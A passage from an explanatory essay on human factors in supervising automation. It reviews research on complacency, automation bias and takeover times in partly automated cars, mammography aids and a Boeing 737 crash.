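Feedback seems to drive much of this. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they were right, the miss rates at 4 and 50 percent prevalence were no longer clearly different, though Song and Wolfe's more sensitive analysis found a small effect even without feedback. Drivers mostly provide their own feedback, and nearly all of it concerns false alarms, because a driver who brakes for nothing finds out at once. Someone supervising a capable car gets even more of this feedback, because each time the car slows for stopped traffic by itself, the driver learns there was no need to step in.

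None of these participants was supervising automation, so applying the dashboard-clip results to a driver watching Autopilot is an inference, though a fairly strong one, because radiologists show the same effect. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20 to 30 percent and suggests that rarity might account for about half of those misses. For a supervisor, the relevant rate is that of dangers the automation fails to handle, which in a good system is far below one in a hundred.

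### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

In the best-known experiment on complacency, participants had too many tasks to watch everything. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh described it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation steered a cursor onto a target with a joystick and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected any that went out of range. The system missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

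For some participants the automation was consistent, catching a fixed 87.5 or 56.25 percent of the malfunctions. For the others it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People with the consistent automation caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changeable automation caught about 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the failures efficiently whether the automation was consistent or not.

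This last result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. People who can do a job well when it is their only one still have attention to give, but they direct it to other tasks, and steady automation gives them reason to. The steady automation in this experiment was far from good, however. Even the better version missed one malfunction in eight, or two every ten minutes, and any driver would stay alert in a car that failed that often.

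Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Many participants who also had to do the other flight tasks missed the failure, and people caught it less often in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Complacency and the vigilance decrement can therefore add to each other. But such a study records only one hit or miss per participant, so it cannot show whether someone who missed the failure had stopped checking or just happened to check at the wrong moment.

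### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove a person was complacent. Attention is limited, so someone with several things to watch should look least often at the ones that seldom go wrong. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, because they happen between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that the person checked less often.

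A simple model illustrates how much less checking a reliable system can justify. Suppose that each check costs c, that failures happen at a rate of r per hour, and that an undetected failure costs L for every hour until the next check. If the supervisor checks every T hours, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average before someone notices, so the average cost per hour is

c/T + rLT/2

Suppose a supervisor checks a system every T hours, each check causes a loss of c, and each hour of undetected failure causes a loss of L. If the system fails r times an hour on average, the average total loss per hour is lowest when T = √(2c/(rL)). Suppose c is 1 unit and L is 50. If the system fails once in 100 hours, the supervisor should check every 2 hours. If engineers improve it so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, the supervisor should check every 20 hours. An observer might blame overconfidence for the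 tenfold drop in checking, but in this model it is the right response to a more reliable machine.

Researchers have replied to Moray and Inagaki by measuring checking directly. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey did so in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), using a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants looked up. Participants generally looked up fewer than they needed, though those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training looked up more. The study does not quite answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, since a reliable aid may not warrant complete verification of every diagnosis.

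The objection is much weaker for a car. The model above assumes that a failure does its damage gradually and continues until someone notices it. At Culver City, there were only three or four seconds in which to notice the danger and respond. A driver who looks up every ten seconds has at most a 40 percent chance of looking during a given four-second window, even before allowing for the time needed to brake. A partly automated car therefore needs almost continuous watching, however rarely it fails. A driver may still find, correctly, that almost every look at the road was unnecessary, and may decide that the radio or a message matters more than one more look. Whether that is irrational depends on how the driver weighs a small chance of a crash that would also harm other people. But a driver who acts this way plainly fails to perform the duty accepted at Level 2.

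### Does more automation make rescues worse?

These experiments mostly keep the kind of automation the same. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey examined what happens as a machine takes over more of a job. They pooled 18 experiments and ranked the automation in each by how much it did. At the low end, automation gathers or highlights information. Further up, it interprets the information, then recommends or chooses an action, and at the top it carries the action out.

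With more automation, people and machines together performed better when everything worked, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These problems were most likely to appear when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. A partly automated car goes well past that point, since it both chooses and applies its steering and speed.

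Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this pattern holds outside simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and found little sign that more automation left the operators worse off. Professionals might escape the effect because they have years of training, work in crews, and know the plant well apart from its automation, whereas many laboratory participants have known their task for only an hour or two.

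Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. They argued that the control room study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance, had assessed the operators' awareness badly and might have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect. These are fair criticisms of the study as a refutation, but they don't show that trained crews suffer from the effect. The meta-analysis is a reasonable guide to what happens to people with little training, including most motorists supervising a car, but the question is still open for professional crews.

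### How a safer system can have a worse supervisor

Suppose, with invented figures, that an early version of a system misses 1 danger in 100 and that the supervisor misses 20 percent of those. Both miss

1/100 × 0.20 = 1/500

of the dangers. Engineers then improve the system until it misses only 1 in 1,000. Failures are now so rare that the supervisor, for all the reasons above, misses 80 percent of them. Both miss

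1/1,000 × 0.80 = 1/1,250.

The automation has become ten times better, but the share of dangers missed by both the automation and the supervisor has fallen only by a factor of two and a half. If the supervisor had still missed 20 percent of the dangers that the automation missed, the two together would have missed only 1 in 5,000, and there would be a quarter as many accidents.

Out of 10,000 dangers, the early system missed 100. The supervisor caught 80 of those, and the other 20 did harm. The improved system misses 10, of which the supervisor catches 2 and 8 do harm. Harmful cases have fallen by 60 percent, even though the supervisor now prevents 2 accidents instead of 80. It is then fair to ask whether preventing those 2 justifies a person's constant attention, or whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

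With these figures, even a completely inattentive supervisor could not have cancelled the improvement, because the supervisor's miss rate could rise at most fivefold, from one failure in five to all of them, while the automation's fell tenfold. But the miss rate of a supervisor who starts out better can grow by a larger factor. Suppose the supervisor of the early system had missed only 5 percent of its failures, so that 1 danger in 2,000 got past both. If the supervisor of the improved system misses 60 percent, about 1 in 1,670 gets past both, and the tenfold improvement in the automation has made the whole system slightly more dangerous. In general, the whole system becomes more dangerous whenever the supervisor's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the automation's shrinks.

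Inattention may not explain all of a rise from 20 to 80 percent, because the failures that engineers have not yet fixed may also be harder for a person to catch. To measure how much of the rise comes from inattention, researchers would need to show the remaining failures both to people who know that one is coming and to people who have just spent hours watching the system get everything right.

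## Why the automation's silence is taken as a sign of safety

A supervisor can look at a danger and still judge that no action is needed. This may be why the drivers in Lee and colleagues' study looked at hazards in good time under automation but acted late. When an automated system usually reacts to danger, its supervisor has a reason to relax whenever it does nothing. That reason is often good, but it fails when the system cannot detect the danger, and the two cases look the same from the driver's seat.

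### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting because the alarm sounds, as when a driver brakes at a collision warning. Reliance means not acting or checking because the alarm is quiet, as when the driver looks down at the radio. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms turn out to be true, and reliance on how often silence turns out to be safe. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast gives a family little reason to run outside, but they can still sleep soundly while it is quiet. When automation fails silently, the supervisor has no alarm to comply with, so whether they check depends on how far they rely on its silence.

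In practice people do not keep the two so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge. They pressed a key if the gauge's reading left a permitted range, which they had to work out in their heads. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

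Students whose alert often missed failures responded to the alerts they did get in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alert. But they kept checking the gauge while the alert was silent, and their work with the joystick suffered. Misses had lowered their reliance but not their compliance, whereas false alarms lowered both. Students who got false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a genuine alert. They also did worse with the joystick while the alert was silent, even though for them silence guaranteed that the gauge was fine. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had found earlier signs of this when they tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. Frequent false alarms also drew those people's attention to the gauges.

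One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms damage people's trust in the whole system more than misses do, because a false alarm is obvious at once while a miss may pass unnoticed. If so, supervisors who don't notice misses have no reason to trust the automation's silence less, and that trust is what makes the misses dangerous. The students, however, were constantly reminded that their alert was unreliable. It missed four failures in five, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had answered correctly. Under those conditions, they went along with a mistaken silence only 5 percent of the time. The driver of a car that drives itself well gets almost no such feedback.

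Students who got false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alert at all. This gives little support to the idea of designers allowing a few more false alarms to keep people checking. Each group had only about eight people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 intervals of driving. An alarm catches 99 percent of these dangers and also sounds in 5 percent of the safe intervals. A million intervals then divide up like this:

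| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 990 | 10 |
| No danger | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The alarm is silent in 949,060 intervals, and only 10 of those contain a danger. The chance of danger is therefore about 1 in 95,000 when the alarm is silent, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. When the alarm sounds, the chance rises only to about 1 in 51, because false alarms far outnumber true ones. So a driver is right to doubt this alarm when it sounds and to trust it when it is silent.

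The general rule is

odds of danger after silence = odds before × P(silence if there is danger) / P(silence if there is none)

For this alarm the fraction is 0.01/0.95, or about 1/95. If another kind of danger, which the alarm cannot detect, is also present in 1 of 1,000 intervals, the alarm can sound only by accident, and equally often whether or not this danger is present. The fraction is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the chance of this danger after silence is still 1 in 1,000. Because the silence is the same in both cases, the supervisor must know something about what the alarm can detect to tell which figure applies.

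A detection rate of 99 percent can hide such a gap. Suppose that all 10 missed dangers are stationary vehicles revealed when the vehicle ahead suddenly changes lanes, as in Culver City, and that such lane changes happen in 1,000 of the million intervals. The alarm stays silent in about 950 of those 1,000 intervals, and 10 of the silent ones contain a danger, which is 1 in 95. A driver who relies on the alarm's overall record will estimate the chance of danger at 1 in 95,000, which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

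Experience does little to correct the error. If each interval lasts a minute, the driver goes through almost 1,600 hours of silence for every danger that the alarm misses, and nearly all of that time seems to confirm that silence means safety. The owner's manual may describe what the alarm can miss, but the driver has to remember this after hundreds of uneventful trips have suggested otherwise.

### Targets without an arrow

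Aids that highlight things give no signal about whatever they leave unhighlighted. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied such an aid for soldiers. Sixteen people, half of them military, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that imitated a helmet display. They searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines, one per trial. About a tenth of the trials also included a nuclear device. Arrows on the display pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier or a nuclear device. The researchers told everyone that reporting the device took priority, and they gave it more contrast with the background to make it easier to see.

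People found mines marked by an arrow much faster than mines without one. But they were less likely to report the device when it was near a target with an arrow. They reported it 72 percent of the time when it stood near a soldier, who had no arrow, and 53 percent of the time when it stood near a tank that had one. The device was always within 15 degrees of the other target, so a person who followed the arrow to the tank would normally have had the device in view as well.

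People in this experiment knew that many targets had no arrow, so they are unlikely to have concluded that unmarked ground was empty. More likely, the arrow captured their attention. It may also have shortened their search, because each trial ended once they reported one target, so someone who found the tank quickly had less time to notice anything else. Some of the gap could also be due to tanks and soldiers looking different.

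A later experiment by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), varied the arrow's reliability. Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either always or 75 percent of the time. The fully reliable cues helped more with the expected targets, but they also drew more attention away from the unexpected ones.

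### Cancers without a mark

Doctors who screen for breast cancer have used software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, known as computer-aided detection. Its makers designed it to draw attention to spots a doctor might overlook, not to judge whether a spot was cancer. One version placed about two marks per case on average, most of them on harmless features, so doctors were used to dismissing its marks. They had less reason to distrust the absence of marks, since earlier evaluations had found that the software detected around 90 percent of cancers.

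In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how mammogram readers behave when the software is wrong. They assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, and chose many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output. They did so badly on the missed cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same cases without the software's output, to find out whether the cancers were just hard to see. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled the patient for further tests.

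| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no mark at all | 21% | 46% |

The unmarked cancers were hard to see, since even readers without the software missed more than half of them. But readers with the software missed far more. All 20 of them missed two of the cancers. Of the 19 readers without the software, 6 caught one of these and 4 caught the other.

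Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the comparison only after seeing the first results. The readers with the software also asked fewer healthy patients to return, which suggests that they were somewhat more reluctant to act in general. That reluctance, or chance, could explain the 9-point gap on the correctly marked cancers, but reluctance would not easily explain the 25-point gap on the unmarked ones. The makeup of the groups does not explain the larger gap either, since the group with the software contained twice as many radiologists and one might have expected it to do better.

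Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the film even to an expert who knew where to look. Excluding them raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33 percent with the software and 54 percent without it. The gap remains, but it rests on only five unmarked cancers, so its exact size means little.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could keep readers from catching an abnormality that the software missed. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never find the abnormality. Or they may find something ambiguous, notice that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. The second is an error of judgement, since the reader has already seen the abnormality.

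Neither habit was foolish, given what these readers knew. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set contained nine, and nobody told them about the change. Some seem not to have noticed. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

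The earlier trial, with 50 readers, had found no significant effect of the software on how many cancers they caught. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports a much larger American study of 1.6 million mammograms, in which detection of invasive cancers was similar with and without the software. Such an average could mean that the software made no difference to anyone, or that readers caught more of the cancers it marked and fewer of those it left unmarked, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Researchers can tell which only by looking separately at the cancers the software missed.

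### A stationary car on a test track

Like an alarm, a partly automated car gives no warning of a danger it misses, but it also keeps steering smoothly and holding its speed, as it would on an empty road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and other researchers at Volvo Cars tested how drivers respond to this. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object that the automation could not detect. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it.

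Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) describe these 76 drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The car, a Volvo XC90, followed a robot-controlled vehicle along a rural track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation, which is called a Wizard of Oz experiment. Sixteen participants received written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers told them all to supervise continuously and to brake or steer whenever they needed to. They also gave examples of things the system could not handle, including an object in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a dashboard message to watch the road, followed by stronger reminders if they ignored it.

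The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and an inflatable car for others. Drivers could first see it from the top of a rise, when it was about 206 metres and 11 seconds ahead. Three seconds later, the vehicle in front hid it. When that vehicle swerved, the object was about 60 metres away, and the driver had about three seconds to avoid it. The car did not brake or give a warning.

This is almost the situation in Culver City, where the driver said he never saw the fire truck. On the test track, inattention in the last moments cannot explain the crashes, because all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road continuously for the final two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, only about half began to steer, and none braked. Afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although they had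 learned before the drive that it would not. About three quarters said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act.

The reminders kept people watching the road, as intended, but some still did not act in time to stop the car from driving into an object. Victor and colleagues concluded that keeping eyes on the threat and hands on the wheel is not enough, because the driver must also understand the need to act.

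### What set the crashing drivers apart

After the drive, each participant rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. Of the other drivers, 26 had low trust and four were in between.

Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos to find where the difference arose. They noted when each driver first showed surprise, for instance by stretching to see further ahead, and when the driver then touched the wheel, steered or braked. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. Drivers with low trust began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust 1.1 seconds before. The drivers with high trust therefore lost time between noticing something unusual and acting on it.

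To explain this, Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers keep comparing what they see with what they expect to see. An object straight ahead appears to grow as the car approaches, and a driver who expects the car to brake by itself will accept some growth, since the car usually lets an obstacle come fairly close before it slows. They point to a simulator study in which the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps the distance, failed to respond and gave no warning. Drivers who had been using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew that keeping the distance was their own job. Suppose that a car normally starts to brake two seconds before it would hit something. Until that moment, the driver cannot tell from the lack of braking that anything is wrong. In Volvo's experiment, a driver who waited until then would have already used up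 a third of the time.

However, the link between trust and crashing is limited evidence that trust caused the crashes, because drivers rated their trust after they had either crashed or avoided the object. Someone who has just hit a parked car may well explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues claim only an association, but they cite another group's experiment that manipulated people's trust and also found more collisions when trust was high. Trust also cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the ones who crashed, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

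Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference to how many crashed or how early they steered. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel, and were reminded if they let go for five seconds, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could take their hands off. This result applies only to an object straight ahead. If the automation had suddenly steered the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel might have resisted by reflex. The kind of object also made little difference to the crash rate. Drivers reacted sooner to the inflatable car than to the smaller garbage bag, but just over a quarter hit the object in each case, so the crashes didn't happen simply because drivers decided that a garbage bag was safe to run over.

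Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the complete drives of 54 participants and found three warning signs of a crash in the half-hour before the object appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had spent little time looking at the road ahead, kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road, or been slow to look up after a reminder. Looking away was the most common sign, and about 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had done it a lot. Earlier attention may therefore matter even for people who are looking when the danger appears, perhaps because those who watched the road all along had a better idea of what the car was likely to do. An algorithm that combined all three signs separated the drivers who crashed from the others very well, but it needs a test on new drivers because the sample was so small.

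It also helped when the car alerted drivers. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second test-track experiment in which drivers did not have to supervise, and the automation asked them to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took control and nobody crashed. From the request, drivers could tell that the car was not going to deal with the problem, which many drivers in the other experiment failed to realise. But the request also gave them more time, because it came before they could see the hazard, so we cannot credit the result to the message alone.

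Drivers on real roads might crash more or less often than those in these experiments. The drivers were on an otherwise empty track with a researcher in the back seat, and they may have assumed that Volvo would not let them come to harm. That could have made them slower to step in than they would be on a motorway. But they had also just learned about the system's limits and received prompt reminders, while a car owner may never open the manual. Nobody in these two experiments drove the same route by hand, so we don't know how many people would have hit the object without automation. With 76 drivers, the 28 percent who crashed is compatible with a true figure of about 19 to 39 percent. Even with these limits, the experiments show that many people who have had clear instructions and are looking at an obstacle will wait for the car to deal with it.

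### A fault that looked like normal behaviour

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people and injuring 120. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the trouble began with the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground and was showing −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, took its height from that instrument, so it went into a mode meant for the last moments of a landing and cut the engines to idle. The aircraft was at about 2,000 feet, but FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* reports that this mode normally engages below 27 feet.

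The pilots would normally have wondered why the engines had gone quiet, but this approach required idle power. Air traffic control had turned them toward the runway late and kept them high, so they had to descend steeply to reach the normal approach path from above, and they also had to slow down. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Safety Board, calculates that for the next 70 seconds the automation did exactly what the crew would have expected. The display showed "RETARD", which also appears in an ordinary descent, so the pilots could not tell from it which of the two modes was active.

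The crew knew the left altimeter was faulty. They were flying with the right-hand autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and Boeing's manuals and training gave them every reason to think this was enough protection. The manuals did not mention that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was flying. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, but he would not have learned this from more experience.

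The fault began to show only when the aircraft reached its landing speed and power should have come back up. According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the speed fell below the intended 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off 24 seconds later at 460 feet. Meanwhile, the crew were working through the landing checklist. To catch the problem, they had to notice that the power had not risen and the speed had not stopped falling. Dekker argues that people are very bad at noticing such non-events, above all when the system has so far behaved as they expected. The autopilot made this harder to notice by raising the nose to hold the approach path as the speed dropped, much as the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 had kept the wings level. When the warning came, the aircraft was too low for the crew to recover.

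Dekker and the Safety Board differ over how much the crew should have done. The Board points out that the aircraft was not yet set up for landing at 1,000 feet, so the airline's rules required the pilots to break off the approach. Dekker replies that nothing at the time suggested to them that continuing was a problem. He also criticises Boeing's advice after the accident, which in his view amounted to telling pilots to distrust the machine and watch it more closely, while a single faulty altimeter could still mislead the autothrottle. His account of why the crew suspected nothing is convincing. But pilots can follow the 1,000-foot rule without suspecting anything, and following it here would have ended the approach before the speed fell too low.

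Boeing and many airlines had known for some time that these altimeters caused problems. They did not consider this a safety issue, because every crew that encountered it had coped, and most crews never reported it. The Safety Board thought Boeing might have realised sooner that it needed to look at the problem again if there had been more reports.

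## How much time and skill a takeover needs

A supervisor who recognises the danger, as the Schiphol crew finally did, still has to act in time and with enough skill to help. Researchers have most often studied the easiest case, in which a car asks its driver to take over.

### After a takeover request

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from the request to take over, or from the event on the road if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Average takeover times for the 520 conditions tested ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

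Some of this variation has known causes. Where experiments compared two conditions directly, the average takeover time changed as follows:

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Having had one's eyes closed | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
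| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal rest on five or fewer experiments each. Age made no consistent difference.

People take over later when they have longer to do it, so takeover time does not simply measure how fast they can act. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare first check the mirrors and settle into a better position. They cite a review in Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), where drivers given 3 seconds to take over took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds took 3.04. The drivers given 7 seconds acted 1.9 seconds later but still had 2.1 seconds more left. Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers improve the sensors, so that the car can request a takeover earlier,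 rather than aim for short takeover times as such.

Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment in which nothing was urgent. Twenty-six drivers in a simulated car at 70 mph either read a newspaper or watched the automation until it asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The slowest drivers might well have taken over sooner if they had seen a reason to hurry, but a request that does not convey urgency may get a similarly slow response.

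In earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, researchers judged that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver to take over and that 10 seconds was adequate. International rules for Level 3 cars also allow 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe figure because they had only averages.

### Why the slowest takeovers matter most

In an invented example, a car gives its drivers 7 seconds to take over. In one group of 100 drivers, everybody takes over in 3 seconds. In another, 95 drivers take 2.6 seconds and the other 5 take 10.6. The average is 3 seconds in both groups, but 5 drivers in the second group run out of time. A design that shortened the takeovers of the 95 quick drivers would improve the average without preventing any crashes.

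Experiments probably underestimate how long the slowest drivers take. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so the published averages leave that driver out. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people drove under several conditions, and people take over about a second faster the second time. Participants in a simulator also know that something is likely to happen, whereas a car owner may go months without a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also tended to have a wider spread, so the average is some guide to the slow drivers, but it reveals very little about the rarest cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

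Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, tested how drivers take over after being woken. Their 24 participants had slept about four hours the night before. In a simulator, they lay back while the car drove itself for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. Then the seat raised them upright, and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds. Drivers woken from the lightest stage of sleep took clearly longer to take over than drivers who had been awake. Those woken from deeper sleep were not reliably slower, but they made more errors once they were driving, which takeover times alone would not have shown. Their hearts were beating faster than usual while their brain activity still had some of the slow rhythms of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues think that stress may have raised their heart rates. With so few participants, the comparison between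 stages of sleep is uncertain.

### What the first movement leaves out

Many experiments count a takeover as complete when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Drivers can do that before they understand what is happening. In some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering violently. So a very short takeover time may come from a driver who acted well or one who grabbed the wheel in alarm.

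After the first movement, the driver still has to steer around the obstacle or stop, and the car needs room for either. Steering can also take much longer to settle than to start. A time budget has to cover all of this. If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to touch the brake and the car then needs 2 seconds to stop, a warning 3 seconds before the obstacle leads to a crash, even though the driver took over in time by the usual measure.

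### When the steering fails silently

Far fewer experiments have studied silent failures. In one of the most systematic, Mole and colleagues tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds. In each 15-second trial, a simulated car steered itself into a bend at about 18 mph. After several seconds, a constant steering error made the car drift, without any alert. If nobody acted, the car would leave the lane after 2.2 seconds in the most severe failure and after almost 20 in the mildest. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each completed up to 192 trials, and in half of the trials they also had to listen for certain letters in a spoken sequence.

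The measure of safety was the margin, meaning the time left at takeover before the car would cross the edge of the lane if nobody steered. A straight line fitted the average margin well, with both times in seconds:

margin left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time budget

With a budget of 3 seconds, the margin is 0.33 + 0.36 × 3, or about 1.4 seconds. With a budget of 6 seconds, it is about 2.5 seconds. Doubling the budget adds only about 1.1 seconds to the margin, because the driver takes over after about 3.5 seconds instead of 1.6.

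Drivers kept about a third of every extra second as margin. They would have kept all of it if they had always reacted after the same delay, and none if they had always waited until the car was equally close to leaving the lane. Mole and colleagues suggest that people respond once enough error has built up over time, so they take longer to respond to a slow drift but do so at a safer point. The line holds only within the range they tested. For a budget below half a second, it would give a margin longer than the budget itself.

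Individual takeovers varied a good deal around the line. About 61 percent of this variation came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35 percent came from differences between people. An employer who hired only quick drivers would therefore still get some slow takeovers.

Listening for letters, which did not require participants to look away from the road, reduced the margin by only about a tenth of a second. It also made their responses more variable, and they turned the wheel about 12 percent less than they would have without the task at the same margin. The small average effect matters more among the slowest takeovers. Mole and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate many drivers, and counted a takeover as too late if less than half a second of margin remained. With a time budget of 2 seconds, 1.3 percent of takeovers were too late without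 the listening task and 4.4 percent with it. With budgets above 4 seconds, the rates were about 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

These rates would probably be higher on real roads. Every trial contained a steering error, though some were too mild to matter, so participants were always waiting for one. They had no traffic to deal with and little reason to look away from the road. But they could not feel the car move or hear its engine, which may have made the drift harder to notice.

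To estimate how much surprise might matter, Mole and colleagues added a one-second delay, about the difference between a first and a second takeover in the studies Zhang and colleagues pooled. They applied it to two ordinary bends where the automation stops steering and the car goes straight on. The car leaves its lane after 1.6 seconds on a rural road at 60 mph and after 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph. With the extra second, they estimated that the car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of these failures. This estimate is rough at best, because the delay was measured mainly in announced takeovers and these failures are silent. The crashes on Volvo's test track, where drivers also had about three seconds to respond after a long uneventful drive, give some support for expecting a large effect.

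### Warnings half a second before the lane edge

Track tests have produced warnings about as late as the one in Culver City. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two partially automated cars on a closed track near Chengdu, China, basing the tests on two crashes from 2022. In one of the crashes, a car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the car hit the guardrail, and the driver began to brake and steer only in the last 0.75 seconds.

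On the track, the cars entered bends at 60 to 120 km/h. In four tests, a car drifted over the lane line 0.42 to 0.79 seconds after a warning, and in three of those the gap was less than half a second. No condition in the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed had an average takeover time that short. The lane-keeping function also switched off as soon as the warning sounded, leaving the driver to steer without its help. Neither car issued an actual takeover request in any test.

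Both cars failed to recognise an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone and a cardboard box ahead, and gave no warning. The failures on Volvo's track were also silent, but in this case the cars' own sensors missed the objects.

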